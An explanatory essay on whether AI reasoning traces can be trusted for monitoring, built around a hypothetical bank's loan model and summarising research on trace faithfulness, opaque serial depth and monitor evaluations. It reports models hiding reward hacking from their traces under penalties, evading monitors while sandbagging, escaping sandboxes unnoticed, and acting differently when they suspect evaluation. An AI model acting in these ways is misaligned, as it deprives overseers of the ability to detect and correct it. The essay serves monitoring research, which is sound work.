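The most direct test of a trace for the man's purposes is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do with a different form. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) runs this test with a second language model, the simulator. The simulator reads the original question, the trace and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer to an altered question. Another simulator makes the same prediction without the trace, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the trace helped.

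The trace can also make the prediction worse. Someone who saw only the man's form, his refusal and an identical form for a woman might suspect that sex mattered. After reading three paragraphs about his debts, the same person might confidently predict that the woman would be refused too. If the model approves her, the trace has misled the reader, even if every sentence about the debts is accurate.

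Hase and Potts alter questions in two ways. They either remove a cue, such as a professor's opinion, or have a language model write a related question, for example one that asks for the least of something instead of the most. They keep a related question only if the simulator and the first model disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't do well just by giving its own answer.

Training can improve the two kinds of prediction by very different amounts. When Hase and Potts trained models to write traces that helped the simulator, a score combining sensitivity and specificity rose by 35 points for cues, while accuracy on the related questions rose by only 2 points. The gains also did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for it. A trace that reliably reveals one kind of influence may therefore be of little use for detecting another.

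Hase and Potts mostly compare single answers, so some of the simulator's errors may be due to chance. The bank could avoid this by asking readers of the man's trace to estimate how often the model would refuse a woman with the same form, then comparing their estimates with the 20% refusal rate it measured.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs counterfactual experiments on ordinary prompts, without planting a cue. Some of the traces contained a false reason for the model's choice. Others contained nothing false but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the choice from them. If the man's trace listed his debts and income but not how the model weighed them, he couldn't tell from it whether paying off a debt would get him the loan.

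## Establishing whether the model needed the trace

When a trace omits an influence on the model's answer, the model may not have needed the trace to reach that answer. For example, a language model can copy an answer that a professor has suggested without writing out any reasoning, so the traces in many hint experiments may only justify an answer the model had already reached.

Korbak and colleagues are more hopeful about harder tasks, because a transformer can't carry out a long enough series of dependent steps without writing. If the most dangerous actions, such as sabotaging a project without anyone noticing, take that much reasoning, a monitor will have something to read. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't have to. Even if the propensity disappears, the model will still have to reason in writing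 on any task that exceeds what it can do silently.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested the argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). As *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* describes it, they used difficult but harmless tasks as stand-ins for complex misbehaviour and checked whether models could hide their reasoning about a certain topic. Monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect when the models needed their traces. Emmons and colleagues concluded that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks that didn't require the trace.

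### How much computation fits between two tokens

A language model writes each token by running its input through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. The necessity argument depends on how many dependent steps the model can complete in one forward pass.

A task can involve a lot of work but few dependent steps. Adding up 1,024 debts one at a time takes 1,023 steps in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes only 10 rounds. It is harder to see a shortcut for calculating the balance of a loan whose interest rate each month depends in a complicated way on the previous month's balance.

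*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to whole models. The paper breaks a model's calculations into operations on at most two numbers, and counts the operations in the longest sequence where each one needs the result of the one before. For example, a ReLU neuron with four inputs takes one step to multiply them by their weights, two to add the products in pairs, and one to apply the ReLU, so its depth is 4.

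Formally, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, an enormous table of answers to every possible input would count as a circuit. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between consecutive readable points in the computation. If every token counts as readable, this is the depth of one forward pass.

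Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths:

| Parameters | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,490 |
| 4 billion | 6,206 |
| 12 billion | 8,754 |
| 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the number of input tokens adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

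The theory behind this comes from work by Merrill, Sabharwal and others on which problems transformers can solve. A forward pass on n tokens can be reproduced by a circuit whose depth is either constant or grows like log n, depending on the assumptions. A transformer that must answer immediately is therefore limited to problems that such shallow circuits can solve. When a transformer writes a trace, each token adds a forward pass that can build on the previous ones, so the available depth grows with the length of the trace.

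This limit matters only if shallow circuits can't solve some problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. A likely example is planning a series of actions whose results are partly random. The existence of such problems follows from conjectures that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call widely believed, but which are unproven. The assumption concerns how far a computation can run in parallel, which is a separate question from P versus NP, so a faster algorithm for a hard search problem wouldn't refute it.

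Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't show that a particular loan decision requires a trace, because the theory describes how the required depth grows with input length, not how much depth one form requires. An upper bound of 11,662 would rule out silent reasoning on a task that needs 20,000 dependent steps. But nobody knows how to calculate the minimum number of steps for most realistic tasks, so someone has to measure what the model can do without its trace.

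### Designs that allow more hidden steps

The bounds also depend on the model's design. In a recurrent network, an internal state passes from one token to the next without becoming text, so the hidden depth grows with the length of the input as well as the number of layers. Some proposed models feed their last internal state back in as the next input instead of a written token. If nobody can read those states, hidden reasoning can continue for as long as the model does this.

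The result can depend heavily on whether a state counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces text through intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if these drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, proposes a rule for this choice. Roughly, a point in the computation counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, and developers haven't since widened the range of outputs or trained the model to read them as another kind of data. Under this rule, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers.

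An auditor can apply the rule before training starts, using only the developer's plans. But ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, so the auditor can't use the rule to detect that a trace has drifted into a private code.

That gap is in the theory itself, which requires tokens but doesn't require them to be readable. Korbak and colleagues fill it with the separate observation that models learn from human text during pretraining, so by default they use words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning a task needs.

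Tokens can help a model even when they have nothing to do with the problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition maths problems without a trace. The model got 77% right, and adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised this by about 12 percentage points. Such filler can't carry results back to the early layers, because its content is fixed in advance. It lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

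### Needing the trace for the answer or for the influence

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues argue that "necessary" covers several situations. A model might need its trace to solve the task but not to handle the property the monitor is looking for. They define four levels of necessity, which the table applies to a monitor checking whether an applicant's sex influenced a refusal. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

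| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The applicant has no income, and the model can refuse at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to work out his monthly surplus from 12 accounts, but can take his sex into account in one final step |
| 2 | Processing the property, which can't affect the answer separately from the trace | His sex makes the model slightly harsher about each account |
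| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row, devoted mainly to the property | The form doesn't state his sex, and the model has to deduce it from a long series of clues |

At Level 1, the trace can't be a justification for an answer the model already had. To test for this level, Bürger and colleagues start the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and measure the probability of each option. They count the trace as necessary if the answer in question has a probability below 1%.

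This criterion suits tasks with many possible answers, where a model seldom gives the right one 1% of the time by luck. Bürger and colleagues used three:

- diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 entries in a patient's record
- diagnosing one of 48 diseases from a synthetic patient interview
- guessing which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competed in from eight facts, such as height and country

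They also included exam questions with hints. They tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and two from Google's Gemma 4 family, the larger with 31 billion. For each fact in a prompt, they deleted the sentence that stated it and measured how much less often the model gave the target answer. The excess fraction then gave a minimum for how often traces should cite the fact as a reason.

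### Influences missing from necessary traces

The clearest failures were in the thyroid task with Qwen3-8B. Among correct diagnoses that needed a trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and an entry on whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never cited either as a reason. In the interview task, the traces also cited sex and age much less often than they should have.

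The percentages are averages over only those patients for whom removing the entry lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by more than 8 percentage points. A threshold of 1% shows only that this model doesn't reach the answer immediately when prompted this way, not that the task takes hundreds of dependent steps.

The omissions may be innocent, since normal laboratory values can differ between men and women and a model might apply the right range without mentioning why. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the entry could instead subtly bias the written reasoning, or that the model could reason about it internally without writing this down. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

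On the hint questions, Qwen3-8B didn't need a trace to reach the hinted answers, as expected. Unexpectedly, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Gemma model reached some hinted answers only with a trace, and still cited the hint too rarely. After-the-fact justification therefore can't explain every omission in hint experiments.

Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the two thyroid entries could have influenced the answer separately from the trace, which would put the failures at Level 1 but not Level 2. They took traces that the model had written without the entry in the prompt and forced an answer at 20 evenly spaced points in each, to find the earliest point after which the most likely answer no longer changed. At that point, they put the entry back into the prompt but kept the trace and the model's internal states for it fixed, so the model had a single forward pass in which to use the entry.

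At that point, the entry's effect was only about 7% of its total effect for sex, and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. The test covered just 13 and 14 patients with one of the thyroid conditions, each with 1,000 traces. It also checked only 20 points per trace, so it could miss the exact moment when the model settled on an answer. Still, effects this small are hard to reconcile with a model that reasons about the hormone levels first and considers sex only at the end.

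### Why other monitors succeeded

These results don't contradict those of Emmons and colleagues. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that the earlier experiments reached Level 3.m, where the model has to spend many steps on what the monitor is looking for. By contrast, a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without being mentioned in the trace.

They therefore suggest that traces become monitorable at Level 3.m when m is large enough, unless training has directly shaped the traces, the model can control them well, or it reasons illegibly. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody measured the level of the earlier experiments. Their own experiments stopped at Level 2 and used harmless tasks and fairly small models, but still took about 5,000 GPU hours.

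OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment that fits the hypothesis. While working on a software task, models had to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem and hide the answer in their code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so the secret task required a trace. Astra could solve these problems while doing the software task, but a monitor that read its traces, actions and outputs caught it every time. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, almost completely failed some problems it could solve when they were its only task.

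The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which made its task easier. A monitor with less specific instructions, or with access only to the traces, might do worse. Astra could also evade monitors while deliberately underperforming on tests, which takes much less reasoning than solving a hard problem.

### What models can do without writing

Fewer tasks require a trace as models get better at answering without one. Researchers often measure this ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time.

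Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output formats that prevented them from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. According to the follow-up on Astra, the median forecast had been for horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028, with an estimate of 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

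In September 2026, Astra reached a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to UK AI Security Institute measurements reported in the system card. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if its training data included the problems.

The follow-up used 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. With so few tasks hard enough that Astra might fail, the standard calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that the range depends on this assumption, and that the data support only a horizon above 8 minutes. That seems right, since nobody knows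 how Astra would do on real tasks that long.

A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Without a trace, Astra solved 55% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-5.5 solved 1%. On crossword questions, Astra solved only 24% and GPT-5.5 solved 14%. Astra's estimated horizon is 19 minutes if the standard is success 50% of the time, but 1.5 minutes if the standard is 80%.

Subramani tested dependent steps more directly, with questions in which the model needs one fact to find the next. In one group, the model must name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a capital city's airport is named after. Some versions name the city, while others give only the river it stands on or a clue to the river.

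| Starting point of the question | Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The city where Einstein was born | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 runs. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps without writing, and Sol two or three. Someone who knew the facts could answer the questions in under two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon in maths doesn't mean Astra can silently do any reasoning that takes a person half an hour. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

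Part of the improvement may come from Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some layers repeatedly before writing a token, and that this alarmed safety researchers. Raschka points out that looping doesn't suppress the trace, and that adding layers would also increase hidden computation. OpenAI replied that it had limited the looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the depth is still bounded, because no hidden state builds up over a whole run.

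Subramani estimates that Astra's hidden depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Astra's maths horizon is more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer can't assume that a modest increase in depth brings only a modest improvement in silent reasoning. Subramani suspects that looping is especially useful because it gives the model several chances to recall facts stored in its early layers.

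### Checking the property as well as the task

The bank can test whether its model needs a trace by starting the model's reply with the words that introduce the decision, so that the model has to answer immediately. The 1% criterion will rarely be useful here because only two answers are possible. To meet it, the model would have to give approval a probability above 99% without a trace, then refuse the same man after writing one.

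The bank can instead compare the gap in refusal rates between men and women with and without traces. In the earlier example, the model refused the man in 60% of runs and a woman with the same finances in 20%. If the rates without a trace were 55% and 18%, the effect of sex would hardly depend on written reasoning. If the gap disappeared when the model wrote no trace, the trace would play a part in the effect, but it could still do so silently, as in the thyroid task.

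For more complicated behaviour, a developer can turn the monitored property into a separate task. Suppose the developer worries that a coding agent will plan sabotage. They can give the agent only the planning problem, in a test environment, and stop it from writing a trace. If the agent succeeds, then in normal use a trace that shows no such planning is weak evidence that the agent hasn't planned sabotage.

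If the agent fails, some sign of the plan probably has to appear in what it writes. The developer should allow a margin for error, because filler tokens can improve a model's silent performance and a model might fail the test on purpose. The monitor also has to read everything the agent writes, including code comments, files and commands, since any of these can store intermediate results. A plan too long for one forward pass might still break down into short pieces that the agent can work out separately.

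The man's case is much simpler because the model only has to read one entry on the form to take his sex into account. It could therefore need a long trace to assess his finances without needing to mention his sex.

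## Checking whether training has changed what the trace shows

A model that can take the man's sex into account without writing about it may still mention it, depending on how it was trained. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many traces and answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, concealing how the model reached it doesn't raise the score. But if the score also depends on how the trace looks, the model can raise it by changing the trace without changing its behaviour.

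Developers have a reason to grade traces. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a monitor that read a coding agent's traces detected reward hacking much more reliably than one that saw only actions and outputs. Reward hacking means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A developer with such a monitor could deduct points whenever a trace mentions a shortcut. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a shortcut always passes, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and the deduction is half a point.

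| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest attempts score higher than shortcuts the trace mentions, but shortcuts it leaves out score highest. Training may therefore remove the shortcuts or only the mentions of them, depending on which alternatives the model happens to try. In either case, the traces no longer mention shortcuts.

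A trace can become misleading without anyone intending it, whereas a bank that wants a misleading attribution has to alter its model on purpose, as with the customer code. For example, a supplier hoping to prevent discrimination might train its model with a penalty for traces that cite an applicant's sex, and the model might learn only to stop citing it while still using it to decide.

A penalty can make traces misleading even if it doesn't target them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with a KL penalty learned to take shortcuts while its traces described solving the problem properly. A KL penalty is a standard deduction for writing text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. A plausible reason for the result is that the original model would have written such traces too, so they were penalized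 less. A developer's promise not to grade traces therefore rules out the most direct cause of misleading traces, but not every cause.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During the run:

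- Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the traces, hacking-related words stayed roughly as frequent. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the traces to stop mentioning hacks, although it comes from a single comparison. It isn't evidence that the penalty caused the additional hacks, since models can discover more shortcuts as any training run continues.

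To see what a monitor would have shown here, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that this number grew in proportion to the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Shortcuts the trace mentions | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Shortcuts the trace doesn't mention | 112 | 459 | +310% |

A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would raise 10% fewer alarms, although the model took 26% more shortcuts. Its sensitivity would have fallen from 89% to 64%. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would show a fall of 61%. Someone who took that for a fall in shortcuts would expect 390 of them at the end, less than a third of the real number. (Words can fall faster than mentioned shortcuts because a trace can mention a shortcut more briefly, or stop discussing shortcuts that the model then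 rejects.)

The expected number of alarms is

(cases with the property × sensitivity) + (cases without it × (1 − specificity)).

A fall in alarms can therefore mean fewer cases, lower sensitivity or fewer false alarms, and the alarms alone don't show which. Google could tell because it also examined the solutions.

The bank can make the same check with its paired forms. In the earlier example, its model refused the man in 60% of runs and a woman in 20%, and 10% of the traces for his refusals cited his sex. Suppose that after an update only 1% do. If the refusal rates are still 60% and 20%, the update changed only how often the traces report the effect of his sex. If the model now refuses both in 20% of runs, the update also removed the effect.

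### Whether a model can shape its trace on request

A model that can control what it writes in its trace could leave something out even if training never penalized its traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, measures this ability, called controllability. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a relevant keyword.

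*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports how often 13 reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their traces, such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 15.4% of traces complied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions of this kind 5% of the time. The models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

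Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised compliance slightly. Prompts found by automatic search also raised compliance, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

These results are reassuring about a model that tries to hide its reasoning on a hard problem, but less so about the man's refusal, because a model can assess his debts without mentioning his sex. Low controllability also wouldn't have prevented the change in Google's training run, where nobody asked the model to leave anything out. OpenAI similarly warns that direct pressure on traces could reduce monitorability even if controllability stays low.

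The 15.4% maximum also doesn't hold for every model. In October 2026, Cheng reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its traces than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. A high score may reflect how a developer trained a model. In the discussion of a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one author suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than later Claude models either because its training put pressure on its traces or because the later models had more reinforcement learning.

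### Pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines which stages of development affect monitorability. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model performs without a trace and how well it can control its trace.

One factor OpenAI studies is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes to the architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase controllability. It calls its measures of both imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent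 models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

The November finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the March results, where training OLMo-3-7B on mathematics cut its controllability by more than a factor of ten. The March results also cover only one small model and one kind of training. An auditor therefore can't tell from the amount of reinforcement learning whether controllability rose or fell, so someone has to run the test before and after training.

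Every developer tries to lower perplexity. In the December 2026 post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover collects evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without a trace, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. If the correlation is causal, ordinary progress in pretraining makes traces less necessary even when nobody grades them.

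Both measures concern what a model could leave out of its reasoning traces, so a worse result on either is a reason to test the traces again, but it doesn't prove that they have become less informative.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. These findings come from tests of models before their release, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

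Two of the tests concern traces. In one, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student 6 minutes at most. In the other, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when explicitly instructed to, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

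Another test used a monitor that checked a model's actions but never read its reasoning. The task was to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach and do. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The newest model in the test, which the institute calls DERWENT without naming its developer, reached 32%.

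Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of runs, and the 45% excludes those runs. It therefore got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so this isn't an estimate for the product customers use. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions.

This monitor read no traces, so the result isn't evidence that traces have become less informative. But if they have, the obvious substitute for a developer is to monitor actions, and at least in this test that worked less well on recent models than on earlier ones.

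Some models also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that in OpenAI's tests, agents wrote markedly less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Traces collected in an obvious test may therefore be less informative, or more carefully worded, than those the same model writes in ordinary use.

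Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI relies on trace monitoring for key evidence of Astra's alignment, so the drop weakens that evidence.

However, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

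### Comparing the model with an equally able reader

A trace might also contain information that only the model can use. The usual way to look for hidden content in text is to compare the text with ordinary samples. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular for traces, because it requires already knowing which traces are ordinary. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign of hidden content either, since it can be a harmless product of training, and text with hidden content can look normal.

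They propose looking at what the trace does for its readers. The model and a trusted reader of similar ability answer the same questions, with and without the trace. The gain for each is

gain = score with the trace − score without it.

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The steganographic gap is the model's gain minus the reader's gain. Suppose the questions are 400 difficult calculations about applicants' debts.

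| | Correct without the trace | Correct with the trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| An equally able reader | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 points. Dividing it by the model's gain gives the normalised gap, 30/40 = 0.75, so the reader can't use three quarters of what the trace gives the model. If both had gained 40 points, the gap would be 0.

With 400 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points if the four scores are independent, so chance could plausibly explain a gap of 5 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 30. The normalised gap is unreliable when the model gains little. If the model gains 2 points and the reader gains 1, the normalised gap is 0.5, but a one-point error in the reader's gain could move it to 0 or 1.

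The reader has to be about as capable as the model. A weaker reader might gain only 10 points from a trace in plain English because it can't follow the arithmetic, which would make the trace look as if it had hidden content. A positive gap therefore shows only that this reader can't use something in the trace, and the model may not be hiding it on purpose. The reader could be a copy of the model from before the suspect training stage, as long as that stage didn't also make the model much more capable.

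In controlled experiments, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. This supports using the gap to detect content that a reader can't decode.

This test doesn't detect omissions. When a trace leaves out a shortcut or the man's sex, there may be nothing in the text to decode, so neither the model nor the reader gains and the gap is 0. Google's silent shortcuts could therefore pass, and so could a bank's model that uses sex only after finishing the trace. A gap of 0 is evidence that the reader can use what the trace contains, but the bank still needs its paired forms to find omissions.

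### Training traces to be informative

If training can make traces less informative, it might also make them more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues test this in their two papers by adding a reward for traces that provide information about the model's own output.

For each prompt, the model writes 16 traces, each followed by an output. The reward compares how probable an output is after its own trace with its average probability after all 16:

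reward = log(probability after its own trace / average probability after all 16).

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. It can't exceed log 16, about 2.77 nats, because the output's own trace is one of the 16. The researchers divide this reward by the output's length, so that the model doesn't gain by writing longer outputs, then rescale and cap it before adding it to the task reward.

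This is also a reward for the trace, but unlike Google's penalty, it depends on how the trace relates to the output, so the model can't earn it just by sounding honest. It also needs no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to fool.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on difficult maths problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor checked the traces for signs of cheating, and the result counted towards the reward. The model learned to write traces that looked genuine and then give answers that exploited the flaw. Adding the information reward reduced both the cheating and the concealment.

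The researchers compared their method with one that uses the correct verdicts. This second method adds a point if the trace leads the monitor to the right conclusion about the output and deducts a point if it doesn't. In the earlier example of shortcuts, this would reverse the incentive, because the model would lose a point for not mentioning a shortcut in its trace and gain one for disclosing it. But someone has to label which outputs are shortcuts. The information reward needs no such labels and preserved monitorability about as well.

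In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues gave extra training to three models whose traces had become less informative after training to shorten them, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In undamaged models, the extra training made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and the traces more relevant to the final answers. Developers may therefore be able to repair some of the damage from earlier training, although success with three deliberately degraded models doesn't show that the method would repair every kind.

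The reward covers information about the whole output, so it can rise without making a particular property easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove that if training adds information about the output without removing any, no property becomes harder to monitor and at least one becomes easier. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this in practice, but in their experiments monitors were usually more accurate when there was more information.

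The reward also uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace that only the model could decode would score as high as a readable one. The traces stayed almost fully legible in the experiments, but a developer who uses this method still has good reason to measure the steganographic gap afterwards.

In the man's case, the reward may also fail to favor a trace that states his sex would have mattered over one that mentions only his debts. If the bank's model refuses him whatever trace it writes, the probability of a refusal is 1 after each of the 16 traces, so they all get the same reward, log 1 = 0.

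## Measuring a monitor and wording the conclusion

The bank can measure how useful a model's traces are to a monitor by testing the monitor on cases where the bank already knows the truth, regardless of how training has affected the traces. Suppose the supplier of the bank's language model also sells a monitor that reads traces and flags refusals caused by the applicant's sex.

The bank first has to name the property it wants to detect. "Biased reasoning" is too vague, because two careful readers could disagree about a trace without either being wrong. "The model refused this man but would have approved a woman who submitted the same form" is better, but the model's decisions vary between runs, so usually nobody can tell whether a single refusal has this property.

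The bank can get around this by creating cases that leave almost no doubt. It tells a copy of the model to refuse men who earn less than €40,000, then runs the copy many times on each man's form and on the same form with the sex changed. If the copy always refuses the man and always approves the woman, his sex made the difference. If it always refuses both, his sex made no difference. The bank collects 300 men's applications of each kind and keeps one refusal from each. Suppose it gets these results:

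| What decides whether to flag | Flags among 300 refusals due to sex | Flags among 300 other refusals | Sensitivity × specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor, with the form, decision and trace | 300 | 3 | 0.99 |
| The same monitor without the trace | 210 | 90 | 0.49 |
| A rule that flags every man with debts under €5,000 | 240 | 60 | 0.64 |

The second row is for a monitor that sees only the model's actions, in this case its loan decisions. The rule in the third row doesn't read the traces. It works because the men in the first group had finances good enough that a woman with the same finances would be approved, so they tend to have smaller debts. A monitor could therefore score 0.64 on this test without learning anything from the traces. The bank should compare the monitor with the best alternative, which here is the rule.

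### OpenAI's evaluations

Guan and colleagues built a large set of such tests for *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the set as 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour in the trace.
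- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and test whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where researchers can measure something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and check whether a monitor can predict it.

The main score is sensitivity times specificity, as in the last column of the bank's table. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of the evaluations, reports the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of this product. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, so the auditor who flags nothing gets no credit for being usually right when misbehaviour is rare.

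However, flagging cases by coin flip scores 0.25 on this metric, while a monitor that catches 20% of cases and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20. Process evaluations use sensitivity alone, so a monitor that reported every listed step for every problem would get a perfect score.

OpenAI tested several of its own reasoning models, including GPT-5 Thinking and o3, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. Most were fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting monitors did substantially better with the trace than with only actions and outputs. Monitors also did better when the model reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user. A good average can therefore hide a property that monitors mostly miss.

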